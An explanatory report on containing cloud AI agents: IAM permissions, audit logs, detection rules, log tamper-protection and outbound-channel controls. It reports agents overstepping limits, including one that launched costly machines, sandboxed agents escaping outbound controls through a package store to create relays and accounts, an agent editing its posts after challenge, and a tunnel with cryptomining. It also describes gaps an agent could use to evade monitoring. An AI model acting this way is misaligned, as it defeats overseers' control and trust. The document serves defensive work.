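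AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* lists three conditions for passing a role to a service. The principal needs permission to pass that role, the role has to trust the service, and both the principal and the role must be in the same account. Using an asterisk instead of the role's name removes most of the protection, because the agent can then give a new machine any role in the account that trusts the machine service. AWS recommends naming the permitted roles, or keeping them under a common path and allowing only that path. It also warns against using tags to identify the permitted roles, because conditions on those tags don't work reliably with PassRole.

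A PassRole grant is safe only if the agent could safely hold the role itself. PassRole is a permission rather than a request, so it has no audit log entry of its own. The role's name appears in the entry for the new machine or function.

### Permission to change permissions

An agent that can attach policies to its own role can give itself any permission its boundary allows. If it can also remove or rewrite the boundary, only the organisation-wide limits still restrict it.

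AWS illustrates this with an administrator, María, who wants a colleague, Zhang, to create users for the company. Zhang's own boundary allows no storage actions, but he can still create a user who has them, so AWS concludes that María in effect trusts him with the storage. To protect it, María requires every user Zhang creates to carry a second boundary. AWS refuses to create the user when he forgets to attach it, and the same request succeeds when he adds it. An agent could also read the refusal and correct its request, so a rule of this kind prevents little useful work.

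María's arrangement must also stop Zhang from changing or removing the boundaries. It denies him permission to remove a boundary from any user, publish a new version of either boundary policy, or change which version is in force. A policy keeps several versions under one name, so switching versions would change the limit while the policy stayed attached. AWS gives similar denials for roles, which agents normally use.

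In the example, Zhang may create access keys for any user except María. That is safe only while she is the only person with wide access, and each new administrator has to be added to the list of exceptions. An agent with Zhang's job could create access keys for any administrator María forgot to add.

### Limits from above the account

Service control policies avoid much of this problem because they are managed outside the accounts they govern, so even an administrator of an ordinary member account can't edit them from that account. A company can use them to deny every action outside chosen regions, or to stop principals tagged as agents from assuming roles meant for people. In a March 2026 post, AWS shows a policy that denies every request coming through its managed MCP servers.

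These policies are easy to get wrong. Another example in that post is meant to let agents manage Kubernetes clusters only through one particular MCP server. It denies a request when the marker naming the server doesn't equal the permitted value. A person's direct request has no marker, and IAM treats a missing value as unequal, so the policy would deny that request too. The version AWS published in April adds a condition that limits the denial to requests from MCP servers. Rashidi finds that every enforcement mechanism in the survey relies on the policy author being honest, and that none addresses mistakes in the policy itself.

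Organisation-wide denials are also the spending limit that takes effect before the money is spent. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that in May 2026 an operator gave an agent full AWS access and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyists' network. The agent launched five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and functions, then duplicated the whole set by applying its template repeatedly. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later cut the bill to $1,894. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

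The task implied a server, so a rule against creating machines would have been too strict, but it did not imply 240 processors or a second set of them. A budget alert would not have helped much, because AWS's budget controls use billing data that can lag by 24 hours. A service control policy can refuse large machine types before AWS starts them. It does not limit the number of machines, so the company would also need a quota on the total to stop an agent stuck in a loop from running up a bill with small ones.

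InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that was charged $14,000 for one day after an intruder stole long-lived keys from a server and used them to run AI models on Amazon Bedrock. No agent misbehaved, but the keys allowed full use of Bedrock when the agency's chatbot needed only one cheap model. A policy restricting the keys to that model would have made the loss far smaller.

### Whose name is in the record

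Permissions and log entries are both tied to a principal. If the test-web-service agent borrows the engineer's credentials, its requests appear in the log under something like "DeveloperRole/developer-session", exactly as the engineer's own would, and the public address looks like the engineer's decision. If ten agents share one service account, as many of OpenAI's workloads shared one credential for the package store, nobody can tell from the log which agent was using the account.

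AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* treats both arrangements as mistakes. It recommends a separate role for each type of agent, with a recognisable name such as "agent-role-" followed by the agent's name. Two copies of the same agent would still share a role, but their session names can distinguish them. When one agent starts another by assuming its role, AWS advises putting the parent agent's identifier in the session name so that the log shows which agent started which.

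| Remedy | What the log entry gains | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One role per agent | A role name that only that agent uses | Which run it was, and who asked for it |
| Session name | A label for the run, or for the parent agent | Whether the label is true, since whoever starts the session chooses it |
| Session tags | Labels such as "AccessType: AI" in the entry that opens the session | The labels are missing from many later entries, which an investigator has to link by session name |
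| Source identity | An identifier for the person, on every entry of the session | Whether that person asked for this particular act |
| Delegation token | The agent and the person together, where the service records both | Anything the service drops from its own log |
| Short lifetime | A new key identifier each time the credentials change | Nothing more about the actor, though a leaked credential is useful for less time |

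Of these, the role name is the best evidence, because an agent can't use the role unless the role's policy allows it to. Labels are reliable only if the code that sets them is. AWS says that callers can't forge the marker its managed MCP servers add, but a company that runs its own MCP server has to trust that nobody has modified the server's code.

A delegation token identifies both the agent and the user it is working for. The agent gets the token by presenting proof of both identities, and it never holds the user's credentials. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore issues these tokens. It also keeps any third-party tokens in a vault separated by agent and user, so an agent can't fetch one that belongs to a different user.

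AWS's log format already has fields for some of this. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes a field called "onBehalfOf" that identifies the person behind a request. AWS's *CloudTrail* describes another that gives the account number of an outside product provider acting with temporary delegated access. Activity can still be harder to trace to a person, as with one of AWS's hosted agents. Its web users share a role, but AWS stamps each user's identifier on the session, so their requests to the agent are traceable to them. The calls the agent then makes to other AWS services appear under the agent's own role.

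### Research and standards on agent identity

Standards for delegation predate AI agents. OAuth 2.0, the common method for letting one program act for a user on another service, has had a token-exchange standard since 2020, with an "act" field that identifies the party acting for the token's subject. When an agent acts for a user, the user is the subject and the agent is the actor. AWS also describes a custom design, built on its Cognito sign-in service, in which the agent is the subject and a separate field identifies the user. Both designs record the same facts, but an investigator who mistakes one for the other will blame the wrong party.

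The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. According to WitnessAI, which sells security products for AI, the paper found that existing guidance was not designed for the full range of agent identity risks. A concept paper describes a problem for a project to work on, so it doesn't yet give companies anything to comply with.

Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey, six propose access controls and only two deal mainly with identity and delegation. One of those two extends OAuth with credentials for agents and turns permissions written in ordinary language into auditable access rules. The other ties each capability cryptographically to the context that issued it, and shows formally that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it.

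Open Agent Passport checks a policy before each tool call. In tests, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy. Its developers assume that nobody compromises the enforcement software. Rashidi also observes that researchers who propose such defences test them against attacks they devised themselves, and that none of their papers compares an access control with a sandbox on a shared test. The Open Agent Passport result is good evidence that a check outside the model can enforce a rule, but much weaker evidence of how many real incidents the rule would cover.

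Shah and Kathrotia work on the records that delegation needs. They cite a study that replayed agent logs and found that they rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. In their own design, the software around the model records who authorised each action and how many times the agent has used that approval. When one agent hands work to another, the software checks that the second agent's permissions are a subset of the first's. Across 240 runs with injected faults, these records exposed violations that ordinary tool logs missed, and the simple checks took microseconds. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults themselves, and the design does not protect against an operator who can rewrite the stored records.

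### Whether narrow permissions leave an agent useful

People who deploy agents can fairly complain that the policy above stops the agent from doing two of the three things the engineer wanted, so somebody has to do them by hand. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely have to choose between unrestricted access to files and constant requests for approval. Given that choice, many will choose unrestricted access.

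Approval steps help, up to a point. In a benchmark of 500 scenarios, run about 7,500 times, agents whose software asks before continuing took fewer unrequested actions than those in more permissive software such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. But each approval takes attention, and a person who has already approved dozens of requests that morning is probably not reading the next one. Another review that Rashidi cites found users stuck between approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy.

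A result from the same benchmark counts against relying on permissions alone. When the researchers removed the sentence that stated the authorised scope, the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. All of those actions were within the agent's permissions. A tighter policy might have stopped some of them, but stating the scope took far less effort. Both are still worth having, because summaries often drop a user's constraints.

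It makes sense to focus human review on the resources whose creation is hardest to undo. An agent can create a bucket without review if the bucket fits the pattern, but a person should approve a public endpoint, a new role or a long-term key before the agent creates it. Each approval should cover only one request, so that permission to create one load balancer doesn't also allow the agent to create a second.

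Temporary grants can also address the complaint. The role sets the agent's maximum permissions, and the agent's software requests credentials for each tool call with a session policy that covers only that call. PORTICO, a research system in Rashidi's survey, withdraws a permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends. AWS places temporary elevation with automatic revocation at the fourth level of its maturity scale for agent identity, above the level it calls "defined", which suggests AWS doesn't expect most customers to start there.

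Many companies can't narrow an agent's permissions for each call, because session policies require control of the agent's code. A company that uses an off-the-shelf coding assistant can only choose the assistant's role and cap it with a permissions boundary. If an engineer configures the assistant with their own role, a boundary on that role restricts the engineer as well. Even a company that writes its own agent gains little from session policies if the model can reach the broader credentials used to request the narrow ones. The code that requests the narrow credentials has to run somewhere the agent can't access.

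For open-ended work, a separate account is often the better choice. InfoQ recommends one for each agent workload, so that the company can block large machines and unused AI models there without affecting anyone else. The agent can have fairly wide permissions inside the account because, by default, it can't reach the company's other accounts. The contents of the account and the organisation-wide limits also restrict the damage it can do. The agent could then set up the test service's role and endpoint itself.

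Even in a separate account, the resources an agent creates under a temporary grant remain after the grant expires, so whoever approves the grant should also set a date for deleting them.

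## What cloud audit logs record and what they miss

Cleaning up after an agent starts with a list of what it created, and the cloud's audit log is the best source for that list. AWS's log, CloudTrail, records control-plane requests for the services it supports, whether AWS carried them out or refused them. In the test-web-service example, it would record the creation of the two buckets, the long-term key and the public address, as well as any attempt that the agent's policy blocked.

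### One entry, field by field

Suppose the agent works under its own role and creates the first bucket, the one the job needs. The entry would look something like this, with invented names and addresses and a few identifiers left out:

```json
{
  "eventVersion": "1.11",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/agent-role-test-web/run-0417",
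    "accountId": "111122223333",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLEKEY",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sessionIssuer": {
        "type": "Role",
        "userName": "agent-role-test-web"
      },
      "attributes": {
        "creationDate": "2026-12-01T09:58:11Z",
        "mfaAuthenticated": "false"
      },
      "sourceIdentity": "engineer-42"
    }
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-12-01T10:02:37Z",
  "eventSource": "s3.amazonaws.com",
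  "eventName": "CreateBucket",
  "awsRegion": "eu-west-1",
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.25",
  "userAgent": "aws-cli/2.30.0",
  "requestParameters": {
    "bucketName": "test-web-files",
    "CreateBucketConfiguration": { "LocationConstraint": "eu-west-1" }
  },
  "responseElements": null
}
```

The "userIdentity" block identifies the principal. "AssumedRole" means the request used temporary credentials obtained through a role, and "sessionIssuer" gives the role's name. The last part of the "arn" line, "run-0417", is the session name, which can be misleading. In a data theft that AWS reconstructs, the intruder's session was named "dev-migration-script", and investigators had to check old deployment records to establish that nobody had authorised a migration. The "sourceIdentity" line identifies the engineer behind the session, if the company has set that up.

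According to AWS, "creationDate" is when the session's temporary credentials were issued, here about four and a half minutes before the agent created the bucket. The access key identifier belongs to those credentials, so an investigator can search for it to find the other requests the agent made with them.

Each log entry records the service, the action, the region and the parameters the agent sent. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* notes that CloudTrail normally omits the parameters if they exceed 100 KB. An entry for a very large request can therefore show which action the agent requested but not the details.

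The source address is where the request came from, in this case the company's server. It can expose a stolen key being used from an unfamiliar place, but it can't distinguish the agent from other programs on the same server. The "userAgent" field describes the client software, but it is only a hint because the client supplies the description.

When an agent submits a template to CloudFormation, AWS's service for building resources from templates, the agent's request is logged as "CreateStack". CloudFormation then makes further requests for the individual resources. In the log entries for those requests, the service's name appears in the "invokedBy" field and in place of the source address, so the address can't be used to trace them to the machine where the agent was running.

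The entry has no "errorCode" field, which means the request succeeded. The entry for a refused request would have one, usually with a message explaining the refusal. "responseElements" is null only because the action returned nothing to record. The request finished at 10:02:37. That time comes from the clock of the AWS machine that handled the request, so the agent can't alter it.

The entry for the second bucket would differ from this one only in the bucket's name, the time and some identifiers. Neither entry would show that the engineer needed the first bucket and did not know about the second.

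### The events that mark a creation

To learn what an agent has created, a defender can search audit logs for a fairly short list of action names. The table lists common ones for the three largest clouds.

| What the agent does | AWS CloudTrail | Google Cloud audit logs | Azure activity log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates storage | CreateBucket | storage.buckets.create | Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/write |
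| Opens existing storage to others | PutBucketPolicy | storage.setIamPermissions | Microsoft.Storage/storageAccounts/blobServices/containers/write |
| Creates an identity | CreateUser, CreateRole | google.iam.admin.v1.CreateServiceAccount | Microsoft.ManagedIdentity/userAssignedIdentities/write |
| Creates a long-term credential | CreateAccessKey | google.iam.admin.v1.CreateServiceAccountKey | Not here: Microsoft Entra's audit log has "Add service principal credentials" |
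| Grants permissions | AttachRolePolicy, PutRolePolicy | SetIamPolicy | Microsoft.Authorization/roleAssignments/write |
| Launches a server | RunInstances | v1.compute.instances.insert | Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/write |
| Reserves a public address | AllocateAddress | v1.compute.addresses.insert | Microsoft.Network/publicIPAddresses/write |
| Creates a load balancer | CreateLoadBalancer | v1.compute.forwardingRules.insert | Microsoft.Network/loadBalancers/write |

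Operation names do not match exactly across cloud providers. Azure uses "write" for both creating and changing a resource, so a search for new storage also finds every later change to its settings. Azure's identity service, Microsoft Entra, records changes to users and application secrets in a separate log. A team that collects only Azure's activity log would see an agent create a server but would miss it creating an application secret.

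The table includes opening storage to others because this can turn a private copy into an outbound channel, even though it creates no new resource. Creating a resource doesn't always produce a separate log entry. For example, when an AWS server gets a public address as part of its launch, the log contains a RunInstances entry but no AllocateAddress entry.

### What the clouds record by default

All three providers record the creation of resources by default. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* describes the free Event history, which holds the last 90 days of management events (CloudTrail's term for control-plane requests) in each region. Customers can't edit it, and changing their other logging settings doesn't affect it. To keep entries longer, customers can set up a trail, which delivers them to a storage bucket. Microsoft's activity log also keeps entries for 90 days, and customers can export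 them to keep them longer. Google Cloud keeps the equivalent entries for 400 days, and customers can't shorten that period.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating and changing resources | On by default | Always on | On by default |
| How long the default record lasts | 90 days | 400 days | 90 days |
| Usual delay | About 5 minutes on average to a trail, not guaranteed | No figure in Google's overview | 3 to 20 minutes |
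| Using resources, such as reading a file | Off by default, charged | Off by default except for BigQuery, charged | Off by default, needs a diagnostic setting |

Ninety days of log retention can be too short. The email account that Claude Mythos 5 opened may have gone unnoticed for almost four months. According to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, the activity log is the only place where Azure stores who created a resource. If an agent leaves a server running in Azure and nobody exports the log, the company may find the server in the fourth month with no record of who created it.

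The bottom row of the table matters more for outbound channels. File uploads to a bucket and downloads from it are data events rather than management events. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* states that CloudTrail doesn't log data events by default and that they never appear in the Event history. With the default settings, the company in the example could discover that the agent had created a second bucket, but not what the agent had put in it or whether anyone had since copied the contents.

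Recording data events is cheap for a small project. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 events delivered to a bucket, so recording a million uploads costs a dollar, plus storage. In one of AWS's pricing examples, 300 million data events in a month cost $300. Sending entries to AWS's log-search service costs $0.25 per gigabyte for delivery and another $0.50 for ingestion, so making the logs quickly searchable may cost more than recording and storing them.

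Companies with busy systems therefore tend to log only certain buckets or actions, using filters that AWS's *Logging data events* describes. A filter that lists buckets by name will miss any bucket an agent creates afterwards. Logging every bucket in the accounts where agents work would be safer.

The data events listed on the same page include activity on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore's code interpreter, browser and runtime. Google's servers for connecting agents to its cloud also write their records as Data Access logs, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, and customers have to turn those on. Much of the record of agents' tool use is therefore off by default at both companies. A bucket created with one of these tools should still appear in the control-plane log, because the tool has to send the cloud an ordinary creation request.

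Even with every audit log turned on, Google Cloud doesn't log access to resources that are open to everyone, which Google says protects the identities of the people using them. If an agent made a bucket public, the log would record the change but not who downloaded the files. Google may also redact a person's email address when a read fails for lack of permission. It doesn't do this for service accounts, which is another reason to give an agent a service account instead of an engineer's login.

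### How late the entries arrive

AWS's figure of about five minutes seems conservative. In *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, Cox (2023) measured a week of log deliveries to storage in the accounts of Tracebit, a company that sells intrusion detection. The average delay was around two and a half minutes, and 99% of entries arrived within slightly more than five. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox could find nothing unusual about the entries that were hours late. These figures are three years old and come from one company, but they suggest that the absence of an entry on the same day doesn't prove that nothing happened.

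The relay that OpenAI's agents deployed on Hugging Face forwarded its first request five minutes after deployment. In an AWS account, even with a delay of only five minutes, an alert based on CloudTrail would probably have arrived at about the time the relay was first used. Audit logs can therefore help operators find and remove a resource soon after an agent creates it, but preventing its creation requires restricting the agent's permissions.

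Fast logging also doesn't help if nobody reads the log. In the DN42 case, AWS's default log would normally have contained the launches within minutes, but the operator learned of them only from the bill.

### How a fixed rule works

The simplest way to have software read the log is a fixed rule, which is a list of field values. The software raises an alert whenever a new entry matches all of them. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent Created by IAM User or Root* is a published example from a company that sells log-search and security software. It is meant to catch someone creating a rogue agent in Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building agents, which could then send data out or give an intruder a lasting way in. In CloudTrail's own field names, the rule amounts to this:

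```text
eventSource         "bedrock.amazonaws.com"
eventName           "CreateAgent"
errorCode           absent
userIdentity.type   "IAMUser", or else "Root"
```

The last line limits the rule to requests made with a user's own credentials or by the account's root user. Elastic leaves out assumed-role sessions because automated deployment systems and engineers who sign in through a company's single sign-on both use them. Legitimate automation varies so much between customers that including those sessions would cause widespread false alarms. The choice is sensible because Elastic publishes the rule for many companies and doesn't know their role names.

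However, this exclusion means the rule misses agents that act through assumed roles. The test-web-service agent's entries all have the type "AssumedRole", so if its role allowed it to create a Bedrock agent and it did, the rule would not raise an alert. The company would miss this because it had followed AWS's advice to give the agent its own role. The rule would also miss a coding assistant that uses the session of an engineer who signed in through single sign-on. It still covers agents and intruders that use a long-term user key. Elastic adds that using a personal key to deploy a production agent is itself a misconfiguration, so even an alert about a legitimate agent can be useful.

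The rule matches only successful requests, so it misses refused attempts, which can be the first sign of trouble. It also matches an action name used by Bedrock Agents. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud consultancy, lists that service among those that AWS closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, with AgentCore as the recommended replacement. AgentCore uses different requests to create an agent, so a company that moves to it would need a new rule. Each time the rule runs, it searches the previous six minutes. If the software filters by event time rather than arrival time, the rule will miss entries that CloudTrail delivers late.

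A company can write a much sharper rule for itself because it knows what its agents are for. The company in the example could use this one:

```text
sessionIssuer.userName   "agent-role-test-web"
eventName                "CreateBucket"
bucketName               anything except "test-web-files"
```

This rule would have flagged the second bucket, probably within minutes. It sets the same limit as a permission that allows only one bucket name, but if the job needs a backup, the agent can carry on, and the flag prompts someone to ask the engineer about the bucket.

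Someone has to write a rule like this for each agent and revise it whenever the agent's job changes, and the rule covers only the kinds of resource creation its author anticipated. Learned baselines, discussed in a later section, are meant to avoid some of that work.

### Protecting the log

An agent with administrator rights over an account can usually stop that account's trail or delete the log files it has delivered. The Event history would remain, but it covers only 90 days and contains no data events.

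The first protection is to keep the log in a different account from the agent. A company with several AWS accounts can set up an organisation trail from its management account. The other accounts can see that the trail exists but can't change or delete it, and by default they can't read its files. An agent with full control of a test account then couldn't rewrite the record of what it did there unless it also obtained credentials for the account that holds the log.

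Write-once storage protects the files even from people and programs with access to that account. AWS calls this feature S3 Object Lock, and it stops anyone from overwriting or deleting a locked version of a file for a set period. Prowler, which makes a tool for checking cloud security settings, recommends either using Object Lock or requiring a second authentication factor for deletions.

Signed digests make it possible to detect tampering that the other protections failed to prevent. They rely on hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly produces a different one. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that once an hour CloudTrail produces a digest, a file listing the log files it delivered in the past hour with a hash of each. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* shows how each digest also refers to the one before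 it. Leaving out names and times, the digest for hour *n* is roughly

*D*ₙ = [ *h*(*L*₁), …, *h*(*L*ₖ), *h*(*D*ₙ₋₁), *s*ₙ₋₁ ]

where *L*₁ to *L*ₖ are the hour's log files, *h* is the hash function (SHA-256) and *s*ₙ₋₁ is the signature on the previous digest. AWS then signs *D*ₙ with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

If somebody edits a log file to remove the entry for the second bucket, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the digest. Changing the digest to match would invalidate its signature, and the forger can't produce a new signature without AWS's private key. Deleting the digest would also be detectable, because the next digest refers to it. AWS's checking command starts from the most recent digest and works backwards, and according to AWS, it reports any period it can't validate.

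When log file integrity validation is on, CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity, so a quiet hour looks different from an hour whose records someone has deleted. Validation is on by default for new trails created in the web console, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*. But the feature only produces the digests, so tampering goes unnoticed until someone checks the logs against them.

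An intact chain of digests proves that the log files CloudTrail delivered in that period are unaltered and that none are missing, but not that they record everything the agent did. If the company never switched on data events, the chain still validates even though the files record no uploads. It also validates if something went wrong before the files were delivered. CloudTrail can later add a note that an entry was late or incomplete, or that an outage prevented a service from logging its events, but the digests don't help find these gaps.

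Stopping the log leaves a visible gap. In an AWS example, a customer turns validation off at noon on 2 January and on again at noon on 10 January. AWS never creates digests for the log files delivered in those eight days, and the new digest chain doesn't link to the old one. When someone stops the trail itself, the last digest can cover events up to and including the request to stop it. An investigator would then know when the record ended and which principal ended it, but would need other sources to find out what happened next.

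A valid entry also doesn't establish who was acting, only which credentials were used to make the request. AWS both writes the entries and holds the signing key, so the digests protect customers against tampering by anyone except AWS. A later section discusses who controls the logs.

### What never reaches the log

The public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud environment are the only entry in the ten-row table of incidents that a cloud's default audit log would clearly have recorded. The other nine rows mostly concern objects that agents created inside applications, at other companies, or on machines already running.

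The administrator accounts in OpenAI's package store are an example of the first kind. The store has its own users, and creating one involves no request to the cloud's control plane. Pods are similar, because agents create them through Kubernetes' own interface. Both systems can keep logs, but a defender has to collect these separately and protect them from the accounts whose activity they record. An agent that becomes an administrator of the package store may well be able to change the store's log.

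Resources created at other companies are harder to monitor. Any creation records for the Hugging Face relays, the PyPI account and the false GitHub identities belonged to those platforms. The organisation running the agent can see at most the traffic to them.

AWS network activity events partly cover resources in other AWS accounts. They record requests to AWS services that pass through a private connection called a VPC endpoint. They are off by default and cost the same as data events. The endpoint's owner receives the record even when the credentials belong to someone else, so a company could see a request that an agent on its server made through the endpoint with a stranger's AWS key. Requests that take another route or go to a different provider don't appear.

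The audit log shows almost nothing of what happens inside a running machine. CloudTrail records the launch of a server and any requests to AWS that programs on it make, but not the commands they run, the files they write or the other network connections they open. A log like this would not show ROME's tunnel or its cryptocurrency mining. Monitoring software on the machine can record new programs and connections, but an agent with full control of the machine might be able to turn it off, so the software needs to send its records elsewhere as it makes them.

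The count of one row in ten probably understates how useful audit logs are in ordinary work, because those incidents came from tests and training, where the agents often created things in unusual places. An agent with cloud credentials and a deployment job will mostly create servers, buckets and roles, as the DN42 agent did, and the default log covers those well. The incidents are better evidence about agents that have left their intended environment, and the cloud's log is a poor guide to what those agents do.

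### Why the agent's transcript is not a substitute

Agents usually leave a transcript of their instructions, reasoning, commands and results. The transcript covers some of the gaps above, since it would include a command to open a tunnel. It also often contains a reason for each request, which an audit log never records.

The agent or the software around it writes the transcript, often on the machine where the agent is working. An agent that can edit files there may be able to edit or delete the transcript, either to hide something or to clear disk space. In the UK AISI tests, the agent on GitHub edited its earlier posts after someone challenged them. The testers didn't control GitHub, but a transcript in the agent's own working folder would have been just as easy to change.

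A complete and honest transcript can still be wrong about what happened. It records the commands the agent issued, but a single command can run a script that creates a dozen resources without listing them. A request to create a storage bucket may time out on the agent's side after the cloud provider has carried it out, so the agent may report a failure even though the bucket exists. If software summarises a long session, the summary can omit the step that created a resource. The reasons an agent gives in a transcript are even weaker evidence, as Anthropic found when it had to withdraw conclusions based on what Claude had said about its beliefs.

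AWS keeps two separate records of its FinOps Agent, a preview service that analyses cloud costs. According to AWS's *Monitoring and observability*, CloudTrail records the requests the agent makes to other AWS services, while an internal journal records its reasoning, tool calls and conversations. An investigator who wants to know both what the agent did and why would have to match the two records by time and session.

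Matching the agent's transcript with CloudTrail entries is worth the effort because agreement between two records is much stronger evidence than either alone when no single party could have altered both. ROME's developers used this kind of matching to trace firewall alerts to their own agent. For this to work, the agent's software has to copy the transcript, while it is being written, to storage that the agent can't change. If the transcript mentions one bucket and CloudTrail has entries for two, someone should investigate the bucket that the transcript doesn't mention.

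## Outbound channels and the controls on them

Anyone investigating an unexplained bucket will also want to know whether anything left the company through it. An outbound channel is any place whose contents the agent can influence and someone outside the agent's intended environment can read.

Even limited access can count as influence. An agent that can't upload a file may still be able to name a folder, and the name can contain a message. The reader can be a person, a program or another agent. The intended environment is the one the people who set the task meant the agent to work in. For the test-web-service agent, that is the company's account and network. For one of OpenAI's evaluation agents, it was a single sandbox, so an agent in another sandbox counted as an outsider.

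An outbound channel can be legitimate. For example, companies ask agents to build public web services, which are outbound channels. Defenders can use the definition to decide where to look, then apply the same test for unauthorised creation as before.

### Four cases

A direct connection to a machine on the internet clearly qualifies, as ROME's tunnel did.

A shared package cache is a less obvious channel because it sits inside the company's network and is meant to bring software in. It isn't a channel if agents can only read from it and it holds only what administrators put there. OpenAI's package store accepted files from agents in many separate runs, so it was a channel even before an agent left the first note there.

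When an agent writes to a permitted code-hosting site such as GitHub, whether the data reaches outsiders depends on who can read the repository. If only the company's engineers can read it, no outsider has received the data. But the site also hosts public repositories and discussions, where an agent with write access can share data with anyone, and a rule that specifies only the site doesn't distinguish these from the company's private repositories.

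In the last case, the agent only changes a bucket's policy so that another AWS account can read the files. The other account then fetches them directly from AWS. A firewall on the company's network can't inspect that traffic because it never crosses the network, so the company has to close this channel at the bucket.

### One upload, followed outwards

Suppose the test-web-service agent works from a server in the company's private AWS network and tries to copy the service's files to a bucket in a stranger's account. The narrow role described earlier would not allow this, so suppose the agent is using an engineer's broader role.

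The server first has to turn the bucket's web name into a numeric address. A name lookup filter checks the name against a list and blocks the lookup if the name isn't permitted. The company's own buckets have names ending in "amazonaws.com", so a filter that permits that ending also permits the stranger's bucket. The filter doesn't stop a program that already has the numeric address. The lookup itself can also leak a little information, because the agent chooses the name and the query may reach a stranger's server.

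The next control is the firewall rule, which allows or blocks connections by address and port. By default, AWS lets a server connect to any outside address. A stricter rule might allow only encrypted web traffic to Amazon's storage service. The upload would still get through, because the two buckets share a range of addresses.

The company may send outgoing web traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. A proxy with an allowlist refuses every domain that isn't on the list, so it stops the upload if the list omits Amazon's storage but lets it through if the list includes the whole storage service. Anthropic warns that the proxy in its coding agent, Claude Code, restricts domains but doesn't otherwise inspect the traffic.

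Many companies instead route requests for AWS services through a private endpoint, which connects their network to a service without using the public internet. This traffic may never reach the proxy. The endpoint can have its own policy that distinguishes between principals, actions and buckets. Encryption doesn't prevent AWS from applying this policy, because AWS receives the request and has to read it anyway.

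According to AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies*, an endpoint's default policy grants full access, and some AWS services don't support endpoint policies. cloudonaut's *Does your VPC endpoint allow access to half of the Internet?* points out that a server using a storage endpoint with the default policy can copy data to other AWS customers' buckets. So an administrator can cut a network off from the internet, add an endpoint to keep deployments working, and still leave a route to any bucket that accepts the files.

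Only a rule about who owns the bucket reliably stops this upload.

### Data perimeters

AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes a set of such rules, which together allow only trusted identities to reach trusted resources from expected networks. For the upload, the relevant rule is a service control policy, which AWS sets out in a post updated in September 2025. In outline it is:

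```text
Deny      every action on every resource
Unless    aws:ResourceOrgID is the company's own organisation
```

AWS compares the organisation that owns the stranger's bucket with the company's and refuses the upload, however broad the engineer's role is.

A service control policy restricts only the company's own principals, so it wouldn't apply if the agent found and used a stranger's credentials. An endpoint policy with the same condition would apply, because it covers every request that passes through the endpoint, regardless of whose credentials the request uses. Such a policy could have kept OpenAI's agents from storing data in a stranger's account only if that account was on AWS and the traffic went through the endpoint.

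The perimeter also covers a bucket that an agent opens to another account. AWS's *Perimeter overview* notes that a resource's own policy can grant access to outside credentials or even anonymous readers. A resource control policy that requires callers to belong to the company's organisation overrides such a grant. The agent can still change the bucket's policy, but the outside account can't read the files.

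Rules about expected networks limit the damage from a leaked long-term key, because AWS can refuse requests made with the key from outside the company's networks.

Without exceptions, the ownership rule blocks legitimate work. For example, AWS's machine-learning service, SageMaker, reads ready-made models from buckets that AWS owns, so a company that uses SageMaker has to add an exception. Partners' buckets need exceptions too. AWS recommends tying a partner's exception to the partner's account number as well as the bucket's name, because the partner might delete the bucket and someone else could then take the name.

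AWS calls these controls coarse-grained, and they don't help with data that stays inside the organisation. The second bucket in the test-web-service example belongs to the company, so copying files into it doesn't cross a perimeter, even if half the staff can read it.

Each control leaves a different record of the attempted upload:

| Control | What it can see | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup filter | The name the server asked for | Each query, if the company turns on query logging |
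| Firewall rule | Addresses, ports and the amount of data | Accepted and refused connections, if the company turns on flow logs |
| Proxy with an allowlist | The domain; after decryption, also the page, the type of request and the content | Permitted and refused requests |
| Private endpoint's policy | The principal, the action and the bucket | Requests through the endpoint, if the company turns on network activity events |
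| Service control policy | The principal, the action and the bucket's owner | The refused upload, if the company logs data events for all buckets and not just its own by name |

Most of these records are off by default. Like the audit log, they don't show why the agent acted, so OpenAI suggests supplementing them with the log from Codex, its coding agent. That log can include the user's prompts, the approval decisions and the requests that the proxy refused.

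### Why "no internet access" doesn't mean "no outbound channel"

Saying that an agent has no internet access usually means that it can't open a connection to an outside machine itself, but it may still be able to ask another program to open one. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, Willison (2026) found that code running there could not make general internet requests but could fetch software packages through internal proxies. A separate tool could download from selected public addresses. Each of those services has its own connections, though these findings don't show a leak.

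On 9 July 2026, during the OpenAI incident, an agent that had already gained control of the machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls refused the connection. The agent then got around these controls through the package store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the store had its own internet access only to download packages, but agents made it send other requests for them.

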